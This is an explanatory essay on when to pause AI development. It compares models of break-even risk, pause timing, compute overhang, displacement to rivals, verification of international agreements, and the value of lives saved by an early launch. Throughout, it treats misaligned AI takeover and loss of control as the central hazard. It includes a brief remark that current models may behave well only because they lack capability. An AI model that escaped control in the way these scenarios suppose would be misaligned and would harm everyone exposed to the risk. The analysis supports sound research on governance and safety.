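How many percentage points a pause removes depends heavily on the starting risk. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5–10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and research worked just as well, the pause that cuts risk from 75% to 40% would cut it from 10% to just under 4%, removing about 6 points instead of 35.

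Gan also asks how much less productive safety research could be before a regulator could no longer keep its promises. In the scenario, the regulator promises to cap the hazard at about 0.049 a month and to delay development by no more than a year. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it nearly six times. Even if all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted rate, for a total of 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, so the regulator cannot keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

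One plan that meets both promises is to spend the first year only on safety, then develop the stronger models while still giving all spare computing power to safety. It works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The remaining risk is 8% at that level and 2% at the fitted rate. Customers would get no service until month 30. Research would need to be more productive if early knowledge loses value as models change.

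### What happens if safety research achieves nothing

Gan then sets the productivity of safety research to zero, and a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk. The pause adds 0.0282 of hazard while the company waits but later avoids 0.201, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

A pause reduces risk only because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. When development resumes, the company has more of it and moves through the later, more dangerous models faster, so it spends less time exposed to each. This reduction changes little with the starting date, but a later pause adds more risk because the model on hold is more dangerous. A 12-month pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the total risk.

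Slowing down steadily has the opposite effect. In one of Gan's rules, the company may spend only 7.7% of its computing power on capability research. Development then takes 30 months instead of 18, so the company spends more time at every level of danger. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

The benefit of the early pause also depends on step hazard being exactly proportional to speed. If hazard rises more than proportionally, a fast catch-up could increase the risk. So the 0.201 does not measure what safety research achieves, and adding it to an estimate of r would mix two different effects.

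### Why the best timing differs

If safety research is productive, the best time for a year's pause in Gan's basic scenario is at the beginning. Bostrom would instead move quickly to the finished system and pause there. The cut-off at month 12.8 can't settle this disagreement, because it is calculated on the assumption that safety research is useless, and Bostrom's whole case for a late pause is that research becomes much more useful once the system is finished.

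Gan and Bostrom conflict partly because they measure delay from different starting points. Gan's month zero is the point at which AI can already fully automate software engineering. A pause starting then would come later than one that began when such a system was still years away, and Bostrom might place some of the later pause's benefits in Phase 2.

They also make different assumptions about productivity. In Gan's basic scenario, a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, and everything researchers learn early protects later models. The paper tests both assumptions with a 12-month pause that moves capability computing power into safety research:

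| Productivity of research at the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Risk removed by starting at once (points) | Risk removed by the best start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

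Starting the pause much later works best only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades, and even then it gains just 3 points over an immediate pause. But Bostrom's burst of progress might be much larger than a tripling, and then the late pause would do better than it does here.

The two models also differ on when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's, all the danger from the new system comes at launch, so a pause just before launch can reduce all of it. In Gan's, training and running each intermediate model is already dangerous, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of development, so a pause near the end comes too late to prevent most of it. Halfway up the capability scale, at about month 15, safety research would have to be roughly 1.9 times as productive as at the start for a month's pause to be worth as much as it was then. If productivity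 tripled by the end of development, it would have risen only about 1.7 times by that halfway point.

Gan's basic scenario also assumes that the danger stops once the strongest system is finished, so knowledge gained at the very end doesn't reduce the risk. When Gan lets the danger continue afterwards, delaying near the end becomes worthwhile, because the extra knowledge reduces risk throughout the period that follows. This version is much closer to Bostrom's model, in which the finished system still has to be deployed.

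Finally, waiting carries different amounts of risk in the two models. In Bostrom's, the AI system stays in a laboratory while the world faces its usual dangers, though he considers that those dangers might rise. In Gan's, the current AI system keeps adding to the hazard even while development stops. A pause is useful only if it starts by month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers, 15.9 if safety research keeps its usual share, and 16.7 if safety research also gets the capability share.

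The best timing depends largely on whether a developer can keep a very powerful system contained while researchers study it. If it can, Bostrom's late pause looks better. If such a system is dangerous as soon as it exists, the pause has to come earlier, when models are strong enough to help with safety research but still weak enough to run with little risk. Greenblatt's proposal is close to this, since he would stop once AI can do the safety work but before it far surpasses people.

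### The estimates in yearly terms

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly figures, but they concern different outcomes and very different years. For example, McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year was about ordinary alignment research in 2022.

| Estimate | Starting risk | Delay | Points removed per year | Proportional fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 50%, existential catastrophe | 1 year | 1 | 2% |
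| Greenblatt, cut of a third | 30%, AI takeover | 2 years | 5 | 18% |
| Greenblatt, cut of a half | 30%, AI takeover | 2 years | 7.5 | 29% |
| Greenblatt, longer pause | 30%, AI takeover | 5 years | 3 | 13% |
| Barnett | 4%, AI extinction within 30 years | 1 year | No figure, but far below 4 | Close to zero |
| AI Futures Project, as Gan reads it | 75%, loss of control | 1 year | 35 | 47% |

The row for the longer pause comes from a separate comment, where Greenblatt said a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less could easily halve the risk. The same reduction from five years as from two would fit with diminishing returns, but he probably wasn't trying to be that precise.

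The AI Futures Project's figure is so large partly because it starts from a very high risk and partly because it covers a single year at the most critical stage. It isn't a forecast for each year of a longer delay. In Gan's model, a second year would remove a similar proportion of the remaining risk, but that risk would already be much smaller.

As with the hazard rate, anyone unsure about the yearly fall in R should use the average of the possible values, weighted by their probability. Someone who gives Greenblatt's lower figure of 5 points a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise thinks a pause would achieve nothing, should still expect the year to remove half a point. Someone fairly sure that Barnett is right can therefore have an estimate well above Barnett's.

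### Evidence from current systems

Public statements about AI risk mostly concern its level. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. It also gives estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. A single estimate of the level of risk doesn't show how fast research is reducing it. Even if one of these people lowered his estimate next year, he might only have learned that AI had been safer all along, in which case a year's delay would not have reduced the risk.

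According to Axios, Hubinger also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That suggests a great deal of work remains, but progress from here could be fast or slow.

Good behaviour by today's models would be weak evidence too. A model may do no great harm only because it isn't capable enough, and that protection disappears as capabilities grow. The danger from the latest models could therefore rise over the next few years even as alignment methods improve.

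Measuring r would require the failure probability of comparable systems at two dates, and for very powerful AI nobody has more than a judgement for even one. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, train it with better methods and count again, but this only measures how much those methods reduced that kind of misbehaviour in that model. To calculate r, they would also need to know how often such misbehaviour leads to catastrophe and whether the same methods work on a much stronger system. In Gan's scenario, the benefit of an immediate one-year pause falls from 60 points to 44 if half of what researchers learn no longer applies by the time the strongest system arrives.

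## How a delay can raise risk or become permanent

The break-even rule assumes that a careful decision-maker can start a delay, use it for research and end it on the best date. Real delays may not work like that. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause on AI, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some would raise the hazard rate during the wait, for example if a recession led to more conflict. Others would slow safety progress, perhaps because paperwork crowds out real work, or because a pause that comes too early makes people unwilling to pause again later. The most serious ones change the rule itself. The pause might never end, AI might advance explosively when it does end, or the work might move to less careful developers. Bostrom gives no probabilities, but one can calculate how likely or severe each problem must be before delay does harm.

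### Pauses that never end

Suppose each year of delay carries a chance p that society gives up powerful AI for good. If that counts as a total loss, it is as bad as an existential catastrophe during the wait, so p simply adds to h. Another year is worthwhile while

−R′(t) > (h + p)(1 − R(t)),

and the break-even risk becomes

R* = (h + p) / (h + p + r).

Even a small p matters a great deal, because h is so small.

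| Yearly chance of permanent relinquishment (h = 0.1%, r = 10%) | Break-even risk | Best delay if R0 is 10% | Best delay if R0 is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 23 years | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 16 years | 23 years |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 6 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 9.9% | 1 month | 7 years |
| 2% | 17.4% | None | 17 months |

Nobody has a good estimate of p. Geneticists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety guidelines, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011 turned into a phase-out that closed its last reactors in 2023. Other countries kept their reactors, however, and only a worldwide ban could end AI development permanently.

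Bostrom suggests that a delay could go on indefinitely without anyone planning it. People may lose their nerve each time the launch date arrives and pick a new one, or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent an indefinite delay, and worries more about one happening under a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

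The terms of an agreement could also make a delay permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that lasts until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep using current AI. If some risk remains however long researchers work, a strict reading of that condition would make the halt permanent.

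The risk that a pause becomes permanent may also come mostly from starting it, for instance because the campaign for it stigmatises AI. Such a one-off risk counts against short pauses more than long ones. If it is 5% whatever the pause's planned length, a five-year pause in the worked case lowers the chance of success from 90% to 89%, while a 23-year pause raises it to 92%.

### When giving up AI is a total loss

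Let a permanent ban be worth a fraction w of a successful launch. The cost of another year is then h(1 − R) + p(1 − R − w), and

R* = (h + p(1 − w)) / (h + p + r).

With p at 1%, R* is 9.9% if w is zero, 5.4% if w is 0.5 and 1.8% if w is 0.9. If w is greater than 1 − R, a ban is better than launching now, and the chance that a pause becomes permanent is a reason to pause. Someone who puts R at 60% and thinks a world without powerful AI could achieve half as much as a successful launch should prefer a permanent ban to an immediate launch.

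On the impersonal view, w depends on whether humanity could become safe by other means. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average, a negligible part of the billion years it might otherwise have. Even if people eliminated every danger except the natural ones, and natural risk were at the one-in-870,000 bound, humanity would last on average less than 0.1% of that billion years. So a ban that lasted forever would be close to a total loss, unless humanity could also protect itself from natural disasters, perhaps by settling other planets.

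But a political ban may not be permanent. Suppose a ban lasts 200 years and is followed by a safe launch. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the world has an 82% chance of surviving until then, so w is 0.82. With p still at 1%, R* is only 2.5%, and the best delay in the worked case is about 14 years instead of one month. Anyone who uses p to argue for haste therefore has to estimate both how often pauses become bans and how long bans last.

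For people alive today, a 200-year ban is as bad as a permanent one. In Bostrom's simplest comparison, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so never launching it would leave them with about 3% of the years they could have had.

### When the pause releases a jump

An overhang is the computing power or methods that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If it multiplies the failure probability by k, a pause of T years still pays as long as

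e^(−hT) × (1 − k × R(T)) > 1 − R0.

In the worked case, a five-year pause cuts R from 10% to 6.1%, so it is still worthwhile if the overhang multiplies the risk by up to 1.57. For a ten-year pause the limit is 2.5, but the overhang is also larger. If the overhang raises risk by a steady percentage each year, that percentage is subtracted from r. Once the percentage equals r, no length of pause is worthwhile.

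The overhang might be very large. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, would hold back AI software while allowing computing power to grow. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, this computing power (the "dry tinder") would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project's own estimate is that every tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

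How much danger that adds depends on how risk rises with speed. If each step is equally dangerous at any pace, as in Gan's earlier pacing model, going faster adds no transition risk. But if the hazard rises with speed to the power of 1.5, a 25-fold acceleration multiplies the cumulative hazard by five. If the deal collapses after three years of research have reduced R from 10% to 7.4%, R jumps to 32%. On these assumptions, the pause is worth trying only if the chance of collapse is below about one in ten.

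Forethought points out that someone who already expects a 99% chance of extinction has little reason to worry about an overhang. An overhang matters most to people who put the risk nearer 10% and expect a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual, because the stockpiled computing power could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

Plan A would deter cheating by giving each side the ability to destroy the other's data centres. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, and each country's chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. The threat would also have to cover chip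 factories and robots, since a country that cheated could use them to rebuild, and by then they might make up most of the physical economy.

Another option is to freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that a freeze would slow software too, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. In its illustrative forecast, AI that can complete half of month-long software tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if computing power grows more slowly. Forethought leans towards starting with a hardware freeze, because adding chips later is much easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. One drawback of a freeze is that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than smaller ones that don't. Another is that software leaks easily. A secret project with 100,000 chips would also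 be a bigger threat if lawful projects had few.

### When the work moves elsewhere

A pause by one developer or country may hardly change the launch date. In the worked case, a rival is two years behind and would launch at a risk of 30%. If the leader waits one year before launching, the chance of success rises from 90% to about 91%. If the leader waits five years, the rival launches first and the chance of success falls to 70%. If it is uncertain whether the rival would launch during the five-year pause, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is below about 15%.

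The rival could also be domestic. Bostrom warns that a moratorium with an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. Anthropic argues that the transition is less likely to go well if authoritarian regimes build the most capable systems first. As an American AI company, Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion could still be right. The break-even rule depends on how much the two developers' probabilities of failure differ, and a repressive government can still be careful not to lose control of its AI.

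Even safety rules can raise the overall risk when a rival keeps developing AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower to the 18-month scenario from the earlier pacing paper. A monthly cap on risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in development, when its models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous models.

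### A clock on agreements

Gan's main question is how long two rivals could keep an agreed pause. The follower starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. At constant research speeds,

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

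where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and catching up takes twice the lead, or 12 months.

In an agreed pause, both countries stop and the gap between them stays the same. But their computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the scenario, so a country that cheats later can move faster, and the other has less time to notice and respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started cheating when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

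Gan then gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating while the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 for an open race. A country that expects to fall back to 1.0 if caught will comply only if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the assumed price, the most monitoring both would accept takes 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection. After 18.9 months, the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, and the agreement no longer serves both countries' interests.

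| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the game's range ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never viable |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never viable |

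The direction of this effect is more believable than the dates. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and they assume milder dangers than those in the scenario. With the scenario's own risks, a race at the start would be so deadly that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until month 6.1, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. The game also assumes that being overtaken during the pause decides the race, although in the scenario the leader would still finish first after restarting.

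Plan A's five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, is much longer than the 18.9-month limit in Gan's scenario. But under Plan A, computing power would be growing much more slowly by then, by a factor of about 1.6 a year on Forethought's reading, compared with 4 in Gan's scenario. At that pace, it would take nearly five years to grow as much as it does in 18.9 months in Gan's scenario. However, Plan A would also bring China much closer to the United States in computing power and algorithms, which would shorten the time to respond from the start.

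### Three forms of pause

Bostrom compares a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead, a moratorium by one government, and an international ban. These delays differ greatly in how likely they are to raise risk or become permanent.

| Form of pause | Chance of becoming permanent | Overhang | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader uses up its lead | Very low, because rivals end the pause | Small, because the pause is short | Low until the lead runs out |
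| National moratorium | Moderate, and higher if it grows out of a broad movement against AI | Grows with the length of the pause unless it covers chips | High, to other countries or to the military |
| International ban | Highest, because work could continue nowhere else | Potentially very large unless it covers chips | Low if verification works, otherwise to secret projects and states outside the ban |

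Using up a lead is the safest form of delay, but only a developer that is ahead can do it, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. A few months could still be valuable if safety research is unusually productive just before launch. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if only the leader pauses, and to 27% if both countries do. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer than that, but a mutual pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

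A national moratorium has some of the worst features of the other two. It can outlast the country's lead, and it creates a bureaucracy that may keep it going, but it doesn't stop foreign rivals. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. A fixed end date makes the pause less likely to become permanent and keeps the overhang small.

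### What time can build, and what haste can break

Governments can use a delay to reduce these dangers. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends preparing verification measures with China. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that verification hardware might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. If monitoring is that cheap, agreements could last much longer than in Gan's main example. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the open collapse of a deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

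Several problems on Bostrom's list also occur without a pause. Companies and governments already compete, armies want AI whether or not civilian work stops, and a race gives the world little time to adapt to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Only the extra risk that a pause causes should count against it. A government can also lift a ban it regrets, whereas a launch could cause an existential catastrophe that nobody can reverse.

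Whether a pause improves the odds can depend on what would happen without it. In the worked case, a five-year pause with a 15% chance that a careless rival launches first gives about a 90% chance of success, no better than an immediate launch by a careful developer. But if the alternative to the pause is an open race that the careless rival has a 40% chance of winning, the chance of success without the pause is only 82%, so the pause adds about 8 percentage points.

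## Counting the benefits to people alive today

The break-even rules so far count a death only when it is part of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. But about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and a successful superintelligence might save many of those who would otherwise die during a delay. On the person-affecting view, these deaths are the main harm of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom examines the implications of that view, leaving future generations aside. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

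### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy as long as

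(1 − R) × 1,400 > 40,

which means as long as R is below about 97%.

The highest acceptable risk is lower if success brings smaller benefits. If success raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, launching would be worthwhile at any risk below 33%. If life also became twice as good, that limit would rise to 67%.

The 97% figure is a poor guide to when to launch, because it comes from comparing launching now only with never launching. Suppose the risk today is 96% and a year of research would halve it. Launching now is better than never launching, but waiting the year raises the chance of success from 4% to 52%.

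### The best date

To find the best date, let m0 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Bostrom sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400, or 2.5% and 0.07%. The expected remaining years of life for a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − R(t)) / m1.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. With R falling exponentially at rate r, differentiating gives

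E′(t) = (e^(−m0·t) / m1) × [rR + m1 − m0(1 − R)].

Waiting therefore pays while rR + m1 > m0(1 − R). This is Binder's rule with the death rate in place of the hazard rate, plus the small term m1, which is the value of the ordinary year people live while they wait. Setting the two sides equal gives the break-even risk,

R* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and R* is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. With the same progress and a hazard rate of 0.1%, R* was about 1% under the impersonal rule.

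As in the impersonal model, the best wait is ln(R0/R*)/r. That is about 8 months from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. Below 19%, launching at once is best. In the 50% case, a fifth of the people now alive die during the wait, and the launch still has a 19% chance of killing the rest, but each person's chance of reaching the long life that follows a safe launch rises from 50% to 64%. Under the impersonal rule, the wait would be about 38 years, and roughly 60% of them would die during it at Bostrom's death rate.

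Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch, because slow research makes waiting nearly useless and fast research soon removes most of the risk. For a 50% starting risk, Bostrom finds that it is best to launch immediately if research removes 1% of the risk a year, to wait 3.9 years if it removes 50%, and to wait 1.7 years if it removes 90%.

Even if success made people immortal, rather than giving them 1,400 years, R* would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because longer lives make both safety and speed more valuable. Some readers had thought the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and suspected that a larger one would favour launching immediately in nearly every case. A much smaller figure has more effect. If success raised remaining life only to 60 years, R* would be 6% and the best wait, starting from a 20% risk, would be about 11 years. The case for haste therefore depends on AI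 largely ending death from old age, but not on exactly how long people would live afterwards.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's 1,400 years with AI are worth the equivalent of 33 years today, and the 40 years without AI are worth 18. Life with AI is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, rather than 35 times as much. R* falls to 15%, so the best wait gets longer. If research made no progress, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk were below about 44%.

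By contrast, a better quality of life after success raises R*. With a 3% discount rate, R* rises to 25% if life is twice as good, but it cannot exceed 34% even if life becomes ten thousand times better, because people who die before or during the launch gain nothing from the improvement. Once life after success is good enough, discounting raises R* instead of lowering it. When life is twice as good, a 3% discount rate raises R* from 19% to 25%, since impatient people don't want to postpone the better years.

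Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The optimal delay in AI grows further when Bostrom accounts for this caution by valuing a life at its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above (safety progress of 10% a year) | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% |
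|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | 25% (20% if that is the starting risk) | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The caution in the last row is fairly mild. Someone with that utility function would bet their life on a doubling at any odds better than 60 to 40, and many people would surely refuse at those odds.

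All these dates assume that the decision-maker knows R. Bostrom also models a decision-maker who initially thinks a finished system is equally likely to carry any of seven risks, which range from 1% to 99% and average 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. The tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Under the best policy, the expected wait is short but greater than zero in most of Bostrom's scenarios, and a system that started out fairly safe is typically released within a year or two.

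### Who gains from an early launch

The average hides large conflicts of interest between people. By the same formula, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year has a break-even risk of 48%. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after success. Counting only years of life, she gains nothing from a launch this year instead of next, however safe it is, and she loses any extra chance of survival that another year of research would have given her. Poor and unhappy people, like those with a high risk of dying, have reason to prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

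Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually mean launching AI sooner. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer, so Bostrom checks whether this age difference reverses the conclusion. He finds that it doesn't, because people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The result depends on what makes someone badly off. If having few years left makes someone badly off, old people get more weight and the best launch date is earlier. If a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little, the young get more weight, the benefit of success shrinks, and the best wait becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He suspects it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over,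 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

People also care about their relatives. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

A government that cares mainly about its own survival will accept a riskier launch than others would. For that reason, Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose such a government will launch once the risk falls to 19%, and its system now carries a 25% risk. If a new technique cuts the risk to 18%, the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have waited nearly three years, and a more careful developer might have launched first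 in that time.

### How many people die in a year

The constant death rate of 2.5% a year is the weakest part of Bostrom's basic model. People can have an average of 40 years left without one in forty dying each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion, while a rate of 2.5% would mean 205 million deaths in the first year. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the model puts too many deaths in the early years, which are the ones that matter for a short delay. This doesn't affect the 97% limit for launching now or never, because that limit depends only on average remaining life.

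Whether one more year is worth waiting depends on the death rate in that year. Putting 0.76% into the formula gives

R* = (0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.0076 + 0.1054) ≈ 6%.

This figure comes from applying Bostrom's formula to his own count of deaths; it does not appear in his paper. It is about a third of the 19% he would get, so a short delay is worthwhile over a much wider range of risks.

The correction also makes the best wait much longer. If the death rate stayed at 0.76%, the best wait from a 20% starting risk would be about 11 years instead of 8 months. But the death rate will rise as the people now alive grow older. If it reached 1% by launch, the break-even risk would be 8% and the wait just under 9 years. From a 50% starting risk, the best wait would be roughly 16 to 20 years instead of nine. Even the late pause in the earlier illustration of Bostrom's research phases would grow from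 15 months to just over two years.

Counting the benefits to people alive today still favours an earlier AI launch than the impersonal view does. An annual death rate of 0.76% is about sixteen times the 0.046% a year obtained by averaging Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates of existential risk.

Better medicine would reduce the pressure to launch. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then mean about as many deaths among them as waiting less than ten does now. One reader complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is, even though he says it could move the best launch date considerably. He also tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as superintelligence is ready to launch. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically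 so at a 3% discount rate, because impatience then replaces most of the pressure to launch that came from the death rate. At 1.5%, they can become very long if the starting risk is high. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more probably be for the worse, for example through new bioweapons.

Readers also mentioned cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, a death during the delay might not be final. Bostrom replied that present methods may have some chance of working, but that hardly anyone uses them.

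### Consent, descendants and what people want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects mainly to whose interests Bostrom counts. Bostrom became known for arguing that future generations matter, but he leaves them out of this analysis and promises to consider them in later work. Häggström regards that promise as a way to deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion. If critics attack the advice to hurry, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what follows from one perspective. Meanwhile, politicians and AI executives may take the conclusion literally.

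Häggström's second objection is that the model counts people's well-being but largely leaves out what they want. He is alive today and cares about future generations, but the model omits that interest. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand. An analyst might reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers that unacceptable paternalism when the outcome may be everybody's death.

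He also says the paper doesn't discuss consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to require that at least a solid majority of the world's population agree.

Bostrom has answered readers who made similar points. He says the person-affecting view may be part of a more complicated moral position and is worth studying separately, but he doesn't claim that it is correct. In his view, an analysis of the odds can inform a decision regardless of who has the right to make it. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He accepts that people may well misuse the paper by quoting it carelessly.

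His answer on consent is reasonable up to a point, because the odds of surviving an operation and the right to perform it are separate questions. But it weakens the comparison with surgery, because patients normally choose for themselves, while a launch would expose eight billion people to the risk at once, including healthy twenty-year-olds who would do better to wait.

Even slight concern for descendants greatly lengthens the delay people would accept. One reader recalculated the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the basic case with a 20% starting risk, they would accept a wait of nearly 11 years instead of 8 months. The launch risk would fall from 19% to about 6%, raising humanity's chance of surviving the launch by 12 percentage points. This version uses the 2.5% death rate. At the true rate, people alive today would lose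 much less life expectancy from the same wait.

The same reader based another objection on Bostrom's remark that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the launch-or-never sum also favours a deal certain to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the sum shows only when life expectancy rises, which doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that people may reasonably object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. Still, it is odd that the person-affecting sum gives the same score to a 19% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 19% of people, since only the second guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

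This reader also worried that the launch would never come, because people next year will also have 40 years left and might again find that the best wait is three years. But the rule sets a level of risk at which to launch, and research eventually reaches it. If the best wait is three years today, it will be two next year, because the risk will have fallen. While recalculating, the reader also found a small mistake in one of Bostrom's tables. For a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

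The model also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine. If only one person in ten did, average remaining life after success would still be 176 years, and R* would fall only from 19% to 15%. Nine people in ten would then face the launch risk and gain no extra years. The model excludes outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including them would lower R*, as giving failure a negative value did in the impersonal model.

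### What faster growth is worth

Delay also costs people income. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In one of his cases, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. According to notes on one of his talks from Princeton's Markus Academy (2023), the highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of people's lifetime welfare without AI to their lifetime welfare with it.

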